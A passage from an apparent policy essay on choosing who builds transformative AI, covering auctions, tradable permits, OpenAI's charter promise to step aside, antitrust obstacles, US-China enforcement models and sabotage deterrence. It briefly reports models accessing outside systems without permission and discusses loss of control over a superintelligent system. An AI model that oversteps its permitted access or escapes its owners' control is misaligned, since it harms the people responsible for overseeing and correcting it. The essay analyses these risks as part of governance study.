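Naudé expects a second prize to make competition less intense and encourage cooperation. That may be right, but the model doesn't let teams choose how careful to be, and in it the prize makes them invest more and succeed more often. A government that wanted to slow development could pay the prize only to companies that agreed to stop at the lesser system. This prize would compensate losers for stopping, and a government could combine it with any of the other selection procedures.

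The tax discourages unsafe development only if companies expect that the government can judge the finished system and collect the money. A company with transformative AI might be too powerful to tax, and before building it, the company could move to a country with a lower rate. Naudé acknowledges that the policies may need better international coordination, but thinks a single country or region, such as the European Union, could bear the cost alone.

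Procurement is the closest of the three to a selection procedure, because a government that gives one company a large contract partly chooses the developer. But other companies can continue with private money unless the government also bars them from developing transformative AI. A company that expects to earn far more from private customers also has little reason to accept strict conditions for a government contract.

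### Who would sell the right?

To sell an exclusive right to develop the technology, a seller must be able to stop everyone else from developing it. A government could enforce such a right among its own companies, but nobody could enforce one among states. A voluntary body like the matchmaker Kapelko proposes could charge labs for its services, but it couldn't promise a buyer that the other labs would stop.

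The countries that control the supply of advanced chips come closest to being able to hold such an auction. Belfield suggests that they could sell the most advanced chips first, or even exclusively, to an allied project. If they auctioned that privilege instead, the United States and China would be in much the same position as the two frightened rivals above, and the suppliers could try to charge both countries in exchange for selling to neither. The United States and China might respond with threats of their own, which the 1996 model leaves out.

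Some recent proposals would auction limited amounts of AI capacity to many companies. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, which would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) explains that participating countries would cap their production of computing power and robots and sell tradable permits to the highest bidders. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, the United States has a cap of 80 million robots in the scenario's 2032, and a permit for one robot costs about $200,000.

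A company that fails to buy one permit can buy another, so it has less to fear from losing than in an auction of an exclusive right. But rich companies could buy permits to keep them from rivals, unless the rules limited how many each could hold. Countries would also have to agree on their caps before selling permits. According to the review, there is no obvious way for the United States and China to divide the robot quota. A limit per person would reduce China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to a limit based on how many robots each country already had.

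*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes limiting only the computing power that companies use to run AI for consumers, because its authors fear that a cap covering training would harm research. Tradable permits for that computing power might make AI more efficient, but they wouldn't determine who develops the next system.

### Who would get the money, and would the richest win?

Plan A would distribute the permit revenue to the public as a "Citizen's Dividend", which reaches $45,000 in 2032. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* likens this to a tax on capital that pays for a basic income. The tax would be relatively hard to evade because companies would pay before building anything, but a small group would still own the machines. According to a comment on the forum post *Job less utopia macroeconomics in the age of AGI*, Plan A gives people outside the United States a smaller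 dividend because its writers thought that more plausible. An auction of the sole right to develop would also treat foreigners worse if the money went to one country's treasury, because they would bear part of the risk without compensation.

The authority could instead spend the money on safety research. Kapelko warns that some research labelled as safety research also makes AI more capable, and that if the fund pays for too much of it, the fund speeds up the race it is supposed to make safer.

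Another option is for the winner to pay the losers directly, which would stop the auctioneer from profiting from their fear. If one of the two rivals in the earlier example wins and pays the other 20, both end up at −10, which is better than the −30 from either auction procedure but worse than leaving the right unsold. If winning were worth 100 instead of 10, a payment of 65 would leave each with a gain of 35, and they would have good reason to hold the auction. Because of the commitment problem, the winner would have to pay before it built the technology.

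Requiring payment in advance favours richer bidders. A careful lab that values the right at 80 but can raise only 40 would lose to a less careful one that values it at 60 and has the cash. Letting bidders pay out of future profits would help the poorer lab, but it would bring back the risk of default. Belfield notes that by 2024 only the four or five largest technology companies and their partners could work at the frontier, so an auction would mostly choose among companies that were already rich.

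Choosing the developer by wealth would be harder to justify among states. A poor country may have as much to lose as a rich one from the wrong choice, but it can't bid enough to affect the result. Even an auction that compensated every loser would leave such countries without a say in who developed the technology.

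## Would a developer step aside for a rival voluntarily?

A developer could drop out of the race in favour of a rival that is further ahead, without any auction or authority. OpenAI promised in 2018 to do this under certain conditions, the only public promise of its kind from a leading AI company. OpenAI has not formally withdrawn the promise, but left it out of the principles it published in 2026. Even a company that wanted to keep such a promise could face obstacles under American competition law, because an agreement among rivals that only one of them will build transformative AI looks like a cartel.

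### How stepping aside would work

OpenAI wrote in its charter that it was worried the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for precautions. It said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

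A developer might step aside because the leader can be more careful once nobody is close behind it. In the 2013 race model, a leader that knows everyone's capability has a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and enmity is 0.5. The leader is ahead by 0.2, so its safety level is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. If the runner-up drops out, the lead doubles to 0.4 and the risk falls to 20%. The runner-up also benefits, because it was going to lose anyway and would rather lose to a team that avoids disaster.

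The benefit of the runner-up stepping aside depends on how capable the third team is. If the third team has a capability of 0.65 instead of 0.5, the runner-up's departure only reduces the risk to 50%. Gan's model also shows that one company's restraint does little in a crowded field.

Real companies don't know who will win, so a company that steps aside gives up a chance at the prize. In the lottery example, racing was worth 18 to the weaker of the two rivals. Suppose the weaker rival also values the stronger one's success at v, on a scale where its own success is worth 100. Racing gives it the 18 plus a 42% chance of v, while stepping aside gives it a 95% chance of v. It does better by stepping aside if v is more than about 34.

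OpenAI's charter implies a v close to 100, because OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else build beneficial AGI. For a shareholder who cares only about returns and owns nothing in the rival, v is zero. The leader could persuade that shareholder by sharing the proceeds. Both companies would do better than by racing if the leader gave up between about 19% and 66% of the proceeds.

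### Who decides that the time has come?

OpenAI named no outside judge in its charter, so it would have to decide for itself whether a rival had a better-than-even chance. It can't see its rivals' unreleased models. A rival that wanted OpenAI to step aside would have reason to exaggerate its progress, so OpenAI would have reason to doubt its claims.

The meaning of AGI is also in dispute. The charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. According to the newsletter Tech Trenches, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "not a super useful term" in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, said in September 2026 that he personally thought AGI had arrived. If OpenAI decides that it has already built AGI, no rival can build it first, and the promise never takes effect.

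The charter also doesn't define a value-aligned, safety-conscious project, so OpenAI could find a reason to reject almost any candidate. For example, it could cite the four cases Anthropic has reported in which its models accessed outside systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), even though OpenAI has disclosed similar incidents of its own. The condition would be harder to evade if independent evaluators set the standard a project must meet.

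Critics argued in March 2026 that the trigger for OpenAI's promise had already been met, so the company should stop competing. Their argument requires AGI to be more likely than not within two years, and a safety-conscious rival to be closer to it than OpenAI. Both premises were plausible but hard to prove. OpenAI could also reply that its two-year condition was only an example of what a trigger "might be". The promise therefore does little to constrain a company that doesn't want to stop.

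The charter also commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI, on the grounds that policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. OpenAI therefore has to compete as hard as it can until it steps aside, when it will have the most to lose.

### What happens to the investors?

OpenAI was a nonprofit when it made the promise. It later added a company that could raise money from investors, but limited how much they could earn. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* presents the promise and the limit as two ways of keeping its incentives in line with a good outcome. The company's operating agreement also put the charter's principles ahead of any obligation to make a profit, according to *What OpenAI told California's attorney general*.

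In October 2025 OpenAI restructured and removed the limit on returns. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object, but required the new company to adopt the charter as its principles for carrying out its mission. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the change, welcomes this as a renewal of the charter's promise to step aside. It adds that the promise does not legally bind the company because it is not in the certificate of incorporation.

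The new structure gives the nonprofit some power to insist that the company step aside. The nonprofit appoints the company's directors, who must consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. It is unclear whether dropping out of the race counts as such a decision. The nonprofit also received 26% of the shares, and will get more if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed.

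Other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the directors in any twelve months. Because the nonprofit holds 26% of the shares, they would need about nine-tenths of the rest. A more immediate obstacle is that most of the nonprofit directors who would have to insist on the promise also run the company. The critics' *OpenAI Report Card* found in October 2026 that nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sat on the company's board.

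Those directors would be giving up an enormous business. In September 2026 OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Basu. An investor who bought in at that valuation would expect to be compensated or to sue if the company stopped competing.

### Does the promise still stand?

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on April 26, lists five principles, which are democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It does not include the promise to step aside, which Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped. The closest replacement is an expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That could mean a joint pause, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to let anyone else finish first.

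Altman did not repeal the charter, however. OpenAI still had the full text on its website in June 2026, including the promise and the two-year trigger. The attorneys general's condition also remains. But OpenAI no longer appears to use the promise as a guide, because its policy agenda of June 3 lists the five new principles as the ones that guide its work (OpenAI, 2026).

The new principles also rest on a different view of what could go wrong. In 2018 OpenAI feared a race, so it was willing to stop competing with a careful project. By 2026 Altman was more concerned about power ending up with a few companies. He wrote on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" to it and that the solution is for no one to have the ring. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, also says that competition helps prevent power from becoming concentrated. A developer who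 believes this has a principled reason, as well as a financial one, not to step aside.

OpenAI still wants some joint restraint. In the November document, Altman and Brockman propose that AI labs agree to limit how far superintelligence exceeds human abilities, with safeguards before each step up (reported in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). All the labs could continue developing AI under those limits.

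### What the companies have agreed to instead

The White House accord of September 29, 2026 is the companies' most prominent joint commitment. President Trump signed it with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. It calls on each company to set up four layers of controls and audits:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
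- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from everyone involved.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards, and accepted that it might later make sense to turn the four layers into law. The accord has no penalties and no limit on speed, and Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. According to Basu, Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start".

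The accord contains no rule about who may develop transformative AI. It is based on the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as reported in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), so it assumes they will all continue. The auditors could tell the public whether a company's controls work, but their role under the accord doesn't include comparing companies or estimating how close each is to AGI, both of which a promise to step aside would require.

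### Why rivals can't simply agree

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or divide up a market, as illegal without examining their effects. Offenders can face criminal charges, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses.

A paid agreement to step aside closely resembles one that the Supreme Court condemned in *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990). Two companies had been competing to prepare Georgia law graduates for the bar exam. One withdrew from the state in return for a share of the other's revenue, and the price of the course rose from $150 to more than $400. If a share of the proceeds persuaded a profit-seeking AI developer to step aside, a court could see the deal in much the same way.

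Good intentions might not protect an agreement between developers from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings. A defendant can argue that an agreement improves competition, but not that competition itself is dangerous. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the main American carmakers of conspiring to delay the development of pollution controls, and they settled without admitting wrongdoing. The case shows why courts and regulators distrust rivals who slow down research together, although AI companies would be delaying a danger rather than a remedy.

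On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google. They want to represent subscribers nationwide, and allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, making subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that most of the alleged coordination took place in public on September 12. That day, Amodei published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably.

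The plaintiffs may struggle to prove that these statements amounted to an agreement, since companies can share an opinion without promising each other anything. An explicit deal to choose one developer would remove that difficulty. The plaintiffs don't object to a company deciding on its own to slow down, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

Amodei anticipated this problem in his essay and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", even if it took no part in them. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new laws to begin the work. Their positions are compatible if the work consists of sharing safety methods. But a waiver for conversations wouldn't cover an agreement that most of the companies stop developing AI. Even if federal agencies promised not to prosecute, only Congress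 could reliably prevent subscribers from suing.

Some senators tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). But Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an exemption. The head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption, and the administration called their request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and argue that the companies can hold safety talks without an exemption.

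Specialists mostly agree that AI companies don't need an antitrust exemption to work together on safety. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts how the law should treat AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety reasons. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. However, the experts were considering a slower pace for everyone, and an agreement that leaves only one developer restrains competition far more.

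### Forms that might be lawful

The simplest lawful course is for a developer to stop competing on its own. The Sherman Act's ban on restraints of trade applies to agreements, and a company may leave a market whenever it likes. OpenAI could therefore stop competing, the first half of its promise, without anyone's permission. Assisting the rival, the second half, would probably require a contract, and lawyers would have to keep that contract separate from the decision to stop. That separation makes stepping aside less attractive, because the company would give up its chance of winning without a guarantee that the leader would slow down or share anything.

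A joint venture would let the companies pool their research. Under a 1984 federal law, courts must weigh a research venture's benefits against its harms, and ventures that notify the government face ordinary damages instead of triple damages. But the law generally doesn't protect agreements that stop members from doing other research, unless the restriction is necessary to protect secrets they have shared. The companies could therefore use this law to build one system together, but they would have trouble using it to stop members from building rival systems.

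A merger could compensate the laggard's shareholders with shares in the leader. The combined company could then close one of its laboratories without making an agreement with anybody. But the Clayton Act bans mergers that may substantially lessen competition. Regulators might allow a leading developer to buy a small or failing one, but a merger of two or three of the strongest would be very hard to defend, and a merger of all of them would be even harder.

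A government order is legally the safest way for developers to step aside. If Congress licensed one developer and barred the others, the losers would be obeying the law instead of making a deal. Without a new statute, officials could turn to the Defense Production Act, which lets them supervise voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that a less anticompetitive agreement would not serve the purpose. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic, but using it to shut down all but one AI developer would go much further and would almost certainly be challenged in court.

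Informal approval from the White House would not exempt developers from antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had propped up petrol prices, even though the companies argued that government officials had known and approved. The signatures on the September accord therefore wouldn't protect companies that used its regular meetings to decide who should build transformative AI.

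## Why would those not chosen obey the result?

A government can make losing companies obey by law, but a losing state will obey only if that serves it better than cheating or fighting. The other states could offer it a share of the benefits and joint control of the finished system, restrict its supply of chips, or threaten to sabotage a secret project. The losing state might also hold back because it fears a catastrophe. The winner's promises are even harder to enforce, because a country with transformative AI might be strong enough to break any deal. So far the United States and China have agreed to discuss AI risks, warn each other of incidents and keep humans involved in military decisions, but none of these agreements limits who may build what.

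### Why a better deal can fail

Two rivals do better by drawing lots for an indivisible prize than by fighting over it, but they may still fight. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon gave three reasons why rational states might fight. They may bluff about their strength, the prize may be indivisible, or they may be unable to commit to a deal. Powell argues that an indivisible prize is really a commitment problem, since rivals who trusted each other to accept the result could draw lots.

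Before the draw, both sides gain by agreeing to it. The loser then gets nothing, but it still has the same researchers, chips and weapons. If it thought before the draw that it had a fair chance of winning a race, it has little reason to think differently afterwards.

The loser also knows in advance that the winner may become strong enough to break its promise to share the benefits.

Fearon identified three situations in which states can't commit themselves to an agreement: one side expects to grow weaker, whoever attacks first has an advantage, or a concession changes how strong each side will be in later disputes. Powell traces all three to large, rapid shifts in power. His examples include the fate of Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938, which affected Germany's strength in the next dispute. Letting a rival build transformative AI could be a far bigger concession than the one made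 at Munich.

Suppose two countries share benefits worth 100 a year, and each has an even chance of winning a war that would permanently destroy 20% of those benefits. Fighting is worth 40 a year to each, so both would rather split the benefits equally. But one country hosts the chosen developer, and once the AI is finished, the host would win a war nine times out of ten. Fighting would then be worth 72 a year to the host, so it would accept no less, leaving the other country at most 28. The other country can foresee this, so it prefers fighting now for 40 a year to waiting for at most 28, whatever the host promises.

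Powell's general result for patient states is that the weakening side fights if Δ(1 − d) is greater than d, where Δ is the rise in its rival's chance of winning a war and d is the fraction of the benefits that the war would destroy. If war would destroy 20% of the benefits, the weakening side fights when its rival's chance of winning would rise by more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half, the threshold is 100 points, so no shift in power would make fighting worthwhile. Nuclear-armed states are roughly in that position as long as each can still retaliate.

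The host could try to compensate the other country in advance, while that country is still strong enough to insist on it. But in Powell's model, the host can hand over at most what there is to share at the time, and most of the value lies in the future. A slower shift in power leaves more time for such transfers, so a speed limit on the chosen developer could make the deal easier to keep as well as making the AI safer.

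### When cheating pays

Instead of going to war, a loser could accept the result in public and carry on in secret. Suppose the prize for building transformative AI is V, the loser's share for obeying is b, and a secret project that goes undetected has a chance s of winning the prize. The other parties detect cheating with probability q, in which case they stop the project, cancel the share and impose a penalty P. The loser obeys if

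b ≥ (1 − q)sV − qP.

If the prize is 100, the share is 10, the chance of success is 30% and the penalty is 10, the loser's choice depends on the chance of detection as follows:

| Chance of detection | Value of cheating | Value of obeying | What the loser does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 18 | 10 | Cheats |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | Is indifferent |
| 80% | −2 | 10 | Obeys |

The chance of detection depends largely on how visible the project's data centres and staff are. The other terms determine how good detection has to be:

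| Change to the example | Detection needed |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Share doubles to 20 | 25% |
| Penalty doubles to 20 | 40% |
| Chance of success halves to 15% | 20% |

With a share of 30, the loser would obey even if nobody were watching. A large enough penalty also reduces the need for detection. If a court could impose a penalty of 100 by closing a company and jailing its managers, a 15% chance of detection would be enough. Companies are easier to control than states because no court could impose such a penalty on China or the United States.

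The condition is optimistic in two ways. First, it assumes that a cheat gives up its share, but a loser that cheats in secret would keep collecting it until someone noticed. If it kept the share when its secret project failed undetected, the probability of detection needed to deter it would rise from 50% to 57%. Second, the loser acts on its own estimate of its chances, which may be too high. A government that believed its secret project had a 50% chance of success would obey only if detection were at least 67% likely, even if the true chance of success were 30%.

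### A share of the benefits

A share deters cheating only to the extent that the loser expects to receive it. If the loser thinks the winner is as likely to break its promise as to keep it, a share of 10 is worth 5, and the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises to about 63%.

The best-known plan for sharing the profits from AI is the windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. Companies that sign it pledge to donate much of any extremely large profits they make from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, by Paolo Bova, Jonas Emanuel Müller and Benjamin Harack, uses the standard race model to examine whether companies would want to sign. In their version, the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no company has to give up its profits while its rivals keep theirs.

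In the main example, two firms race. Without a clause, the formulas give a 23% risk of disaster and an expected payoff of 0.58 for each firm, where 1 is the value of winning safely. If both firms pledge the entire prize, neither has a reason to cut safety to win, and the risk of disaster disappears. Both are then better off as long as they value a donated dollar at 58 cents or more. In a more dangerous race with a 67% risk, each firm's expected payoff is only 0.17, so they need to value a donated dollar at only 17 cents or more.

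A company might sign and then want to leave after learning it was ahead. Bova, Müller and Harack find that this is seldom a problem, because the leader also gains from a safer race. Suppose a leader would have a 40% chance of avoiding disaster without a clause and values a donated dollar at 70 cents. By pledging 68% of the prize, it could make the race completely safe and raise its expected payoff from 0.4 to 0.8. A leader that had already pledged everything would wish it had pledged less, but would still prefer that pledge to no clause.

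This result covers only companies that are still competing. Once a company has won safely, the clause costs it money and no longer protects it from anything. Bova, Müller and Harack call this the largest concern, and note that the winner might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. Because the clause sends the money to good causes, a losing company has a reason to obey only if it cares about those causes or if part of the money goes to companies that stopped.

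Losers might trust shares in the chosen developer more than a promise of future donations. When AT&T gave up its own satellite system, it bought more than a quarter of Comsat. A loser that doubted the winner's promises could sell some of its shares before the developer made any profit. This protection is weaker between states, because the host's government could seize foreigners' shares, and buyers who feared that would pay less for them.

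A share of the money also doesn't protect a country that fears domination. Suppose a rival's victory would reduce the loser's security by an amount worth 50. The loser suffers this loss if it obeys or if it cheats and fails, and avoids it only if its secret project succeeds. In the example, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 50% to 64%. To bring it back to 50%, the winner would have to raise the loser's share from 10 to about 17.5, or give the loser some control over what it fears.

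### Joint custody of the winner's system

Under joint custody, the winner could not use or copy its AI alone. Forethought's plan to divide a model's encrypted weights among the founding countries is one example. In Powell's terms, joint custody limits how much stronger the host becomes. If it kept the host's chance of winning a war to 70% instead of 90%, fighting would be worth 56 a year to the host, leaving up to 44 for the other country. That is more than the 40 the other country could get by fighting now, so it would have a reason to wait. The safeguards can let the host become stronger, as long as they keep the rise in its chance of winning below 25 points.

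The safeguards would also have to work in a crisis. A host country that decided to seize the system could send soldiers to data centres on its own soil, and its engineers might be able to train a new model even if the other countries destroyed the old one. Putting half of the data centres in each rival's territory would make a seizure less rewarding, because the other side would still have its half. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan proposed spreading nuclear plants among countries for the same reason.

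Like Forethought's kill switches, this arrangement would let either country block the project during an unrelated dispute. If both could run the system after a breakdown, each would have something close to its own transformative AI. That is safer for the loser than a monopoly, but it takes away part of what the winner was supposed to gain. A host that expected to win a race outright might therefore refuse joint custody. The strongest candidate would have to accept it before the selection, because afterwards it would have less need to.

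### Control of the chip supply

A shortage of chips makes a secret project less likely to succeed. In the example, this helps more than doubling the share or the penalty. The United States already restricts China's supply of chips, and in mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to tighten the limits. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the new measures also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese organisations can rent computing power.

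Export restrictions that apply whether or not the buyer keeps an agreement are a poor way to enforce it. To deter cheating, a supplier has to threaten to stop deliveries that the buyer depends on. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China could still buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip under licence but had ordered few while it built up its own chip industry, which he thinks is many years behind. Even so, the fewer American chips China uses, the less it would lose by breaking a deal.

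The United States could instead promise regular deliveries of chips for as long as China complied. These would add to China's share of the benefits, but China could also use the chips in a secret project. If deliveries raised the value of obeying from 10 to 20 but also raised the secret project's chance of success from 30% to 45%, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating would fall only from 50% to about 45%.

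A cut-off would also take time to work, because the cheat would keep the chips it had already installed. In Gan's model, labs' computing power doubles every six months. If two countries started equal and one stopped receiving chips, it would still have half as much computing power as the other after six months and a quarter as much after a year. A country that was close to developing transformative AI might finish within that year.

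The supply chain is also easier to use against China than against the United States. American companies depend on foreign chipmakers, but those chipmakers are based in allied countries that rely on the United States for their defence and might be reluctant to enforce an agreement against it.

Beijing already sees American chip restrictions as a way to keep China behind. In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown and sought China's cooperation, but wanted to keep the restrictions. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and that the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". China may well see a treaty enforced by American chip controls the same way, unless the treaty also lets China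 restrain the United States.

### Threats of sabotage

If a state defied the result, other states might be able to sabotage its AI project even if they couldn't punish it in court. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state that seeks dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, and that this prospect can deter it from trying. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Rivals might begin with covert cyberattacks on a training run and, if those failed, bomb data centres.

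The threat of sabotage is credible because a country that destroyed a rival's project in time would remove the danger to itself. Nuclear retaliation, by contrast, can't undo the attack that provoked it.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, explain why even a nuclear power might risk such an attack on another. If superintelligence could stop a country from retaliating with nuclear weapons, a rival building it would threaten that country's survival. The country might think a limited strike before the rival finished was less dangerous than waiting, especially if it used only conventional weapons or cyberattacks and expected a limited response.

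By one account, a country could race without a serious risk of attack in three circumstances: its rivals don't understand what superintelligence could do, they don't know about the project, or they believe they can win. A public selection procedure would remove all three, because the losers would know what the technology was for and who was building it, and would have agreed not to compete. The chosen developer could therefore be in more danger of attack than a company slightly ahead in a race.

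The threat would also give the losers some power over the winner. While its data centres were vulnerable, the winner would have a reason to honour its promises. But the losers would have to act before the AI could defend itself or its owner, and they might not know when that point was near.

Sabotage may also fail or backfire. An attacker can destroy a data centre without destroying every copy of the model, and may not know how much progress the attack has undone. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq turned to a larger, secret weapons programme. An AI developer that feared attack would also have a reason to hide and fortify its sites, which would make inspection harder. A government might also mistake an ordinary failure for sabotage and retaliate against an innocent country.

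### Fear of catastrophe

A loser may obey because it thinks cheating is too dangerous. Suppose an undetected secret project would add a 20% chance of a catastrophe that the loser considers as bad as losing 50. This expected loss of 10 reduces the value of undetected cheating from 30 to 20, so the chance of detection needed to deter cheating falls from 50% to 33%.

Katzke and Futerman argue that informed governments should be this worried, because a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. They accept, for the sake of argument, the two assumptions behind the case for racing. One is that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and the other is that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. From these assumptions they derive three dangers, each of which a country would have to overcome to win:

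- Its rivals might start a war to stop the project.
- It might lose control of the system, and a machine that could defeat a rival superpower's army could also defeat its owner's. A decisive advantage requires a very rapid leap in ability, which is also when loss of control is most likely.
- Even if it kept control, the few people in charge would have unprecedented power at home. A race also requires speed and secrecy, which exclude the public. The United States could therefore win the race and lose the democracy it meant to protect.

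Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint and races only because it expects the others to. This is essentially the coordination game in the RAND study. If they are right, a state that is not chosen needs reassurance more than punishment, and good inspections could be enough to make it obey.

Their argument is strong against people who want to race for a decisive advantage. It is a weaker reason to expect obedience, because it persuades only governments that take the dangers seriously. If several governments are not chosen, the one that worries least is the most likely to cheat. A government may also accept that racing is dangerous in general but trust its own engineers to keep their AI under control.

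The dangers also depend on how suddenly the technology arrives. Katzke and Futerman point out that if transformative AI spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, other countries could probably keep up militarily. Those not chosen would then have less reason to attack the chosen developer. They would also gain less by cheating, so a modest share of the benefits might satisfy them.

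But if the leap is sudden, the argument applies to the chosen developer as well as to a race. A country that feared war, loss of control and concentrated power would not want its rival to build superintelligence alone, even slowly and by agreement. It might stop its own project out of fear, but it would probably demand that everyone else stop too. Katzke and Futerman recommend an agreement not to pursue superintelligence, which is different from an agreement on who may build it. A fearful loser would accept a designated developer only if the winner offered slow development and joint custody as well as money.

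### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China held an official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 they held the first one within their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. In their separate accounts, the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and expected the next exchange "by November 2026", while China called it the AI Dialogue and expected the exchange "in November 2026" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the leaders' summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

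In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel, which incidents each would have to report, or what should happen after an alert. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that without shared criteria one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

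Some of the proposals for November would fill these gaps. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a Chinese state media account, suggests that the two countries define what counts as a major risk, agree on how quickly to report one, and decide what to do about a country that fails to report. Agreed consequences for not reporting would be a small version of the penalty in the compliance condition. On the American side, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the dialogue to cover shared testing methods. Using the same tests would also make it easier for evaluators in both countries to agree on a pass mark for developers.

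It is unclear whether the US-China AI dialogue scheduled for November took place. President Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But that was a leaders' meeting, separate from the dialogue, and on November 24 Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue as scheduled for that month. By early December neither government appeared to have announced that it had happened.

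The promise about military decisions would prevent a machine from starting a war on its own. It offers little protection to a country that has fallen behind, because a human commander with far better AI could still order an attack. Bessent also said competition over AI would not affect the promise, and American labs needed to keep their lead.

In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Xi's position is easier to take for a country that is behind, since joint rules might slow the country ahead more. Analysts told CNA that the new American chip restrictions would test relations (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026). The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs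 until January 10, 2027 (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

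## Could a secret rival project be detected in time?

A project big enough to match today's leading developers would be hard to hide, because it would need tens of thousands of specialised chips and the power to run them. Smaller projects are much easier to hide, and better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a developer needs. The other parties also have to find the project early enough to respond. In one recent model, the time they have falls by more than half within two years.

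### What inspectors would have to check

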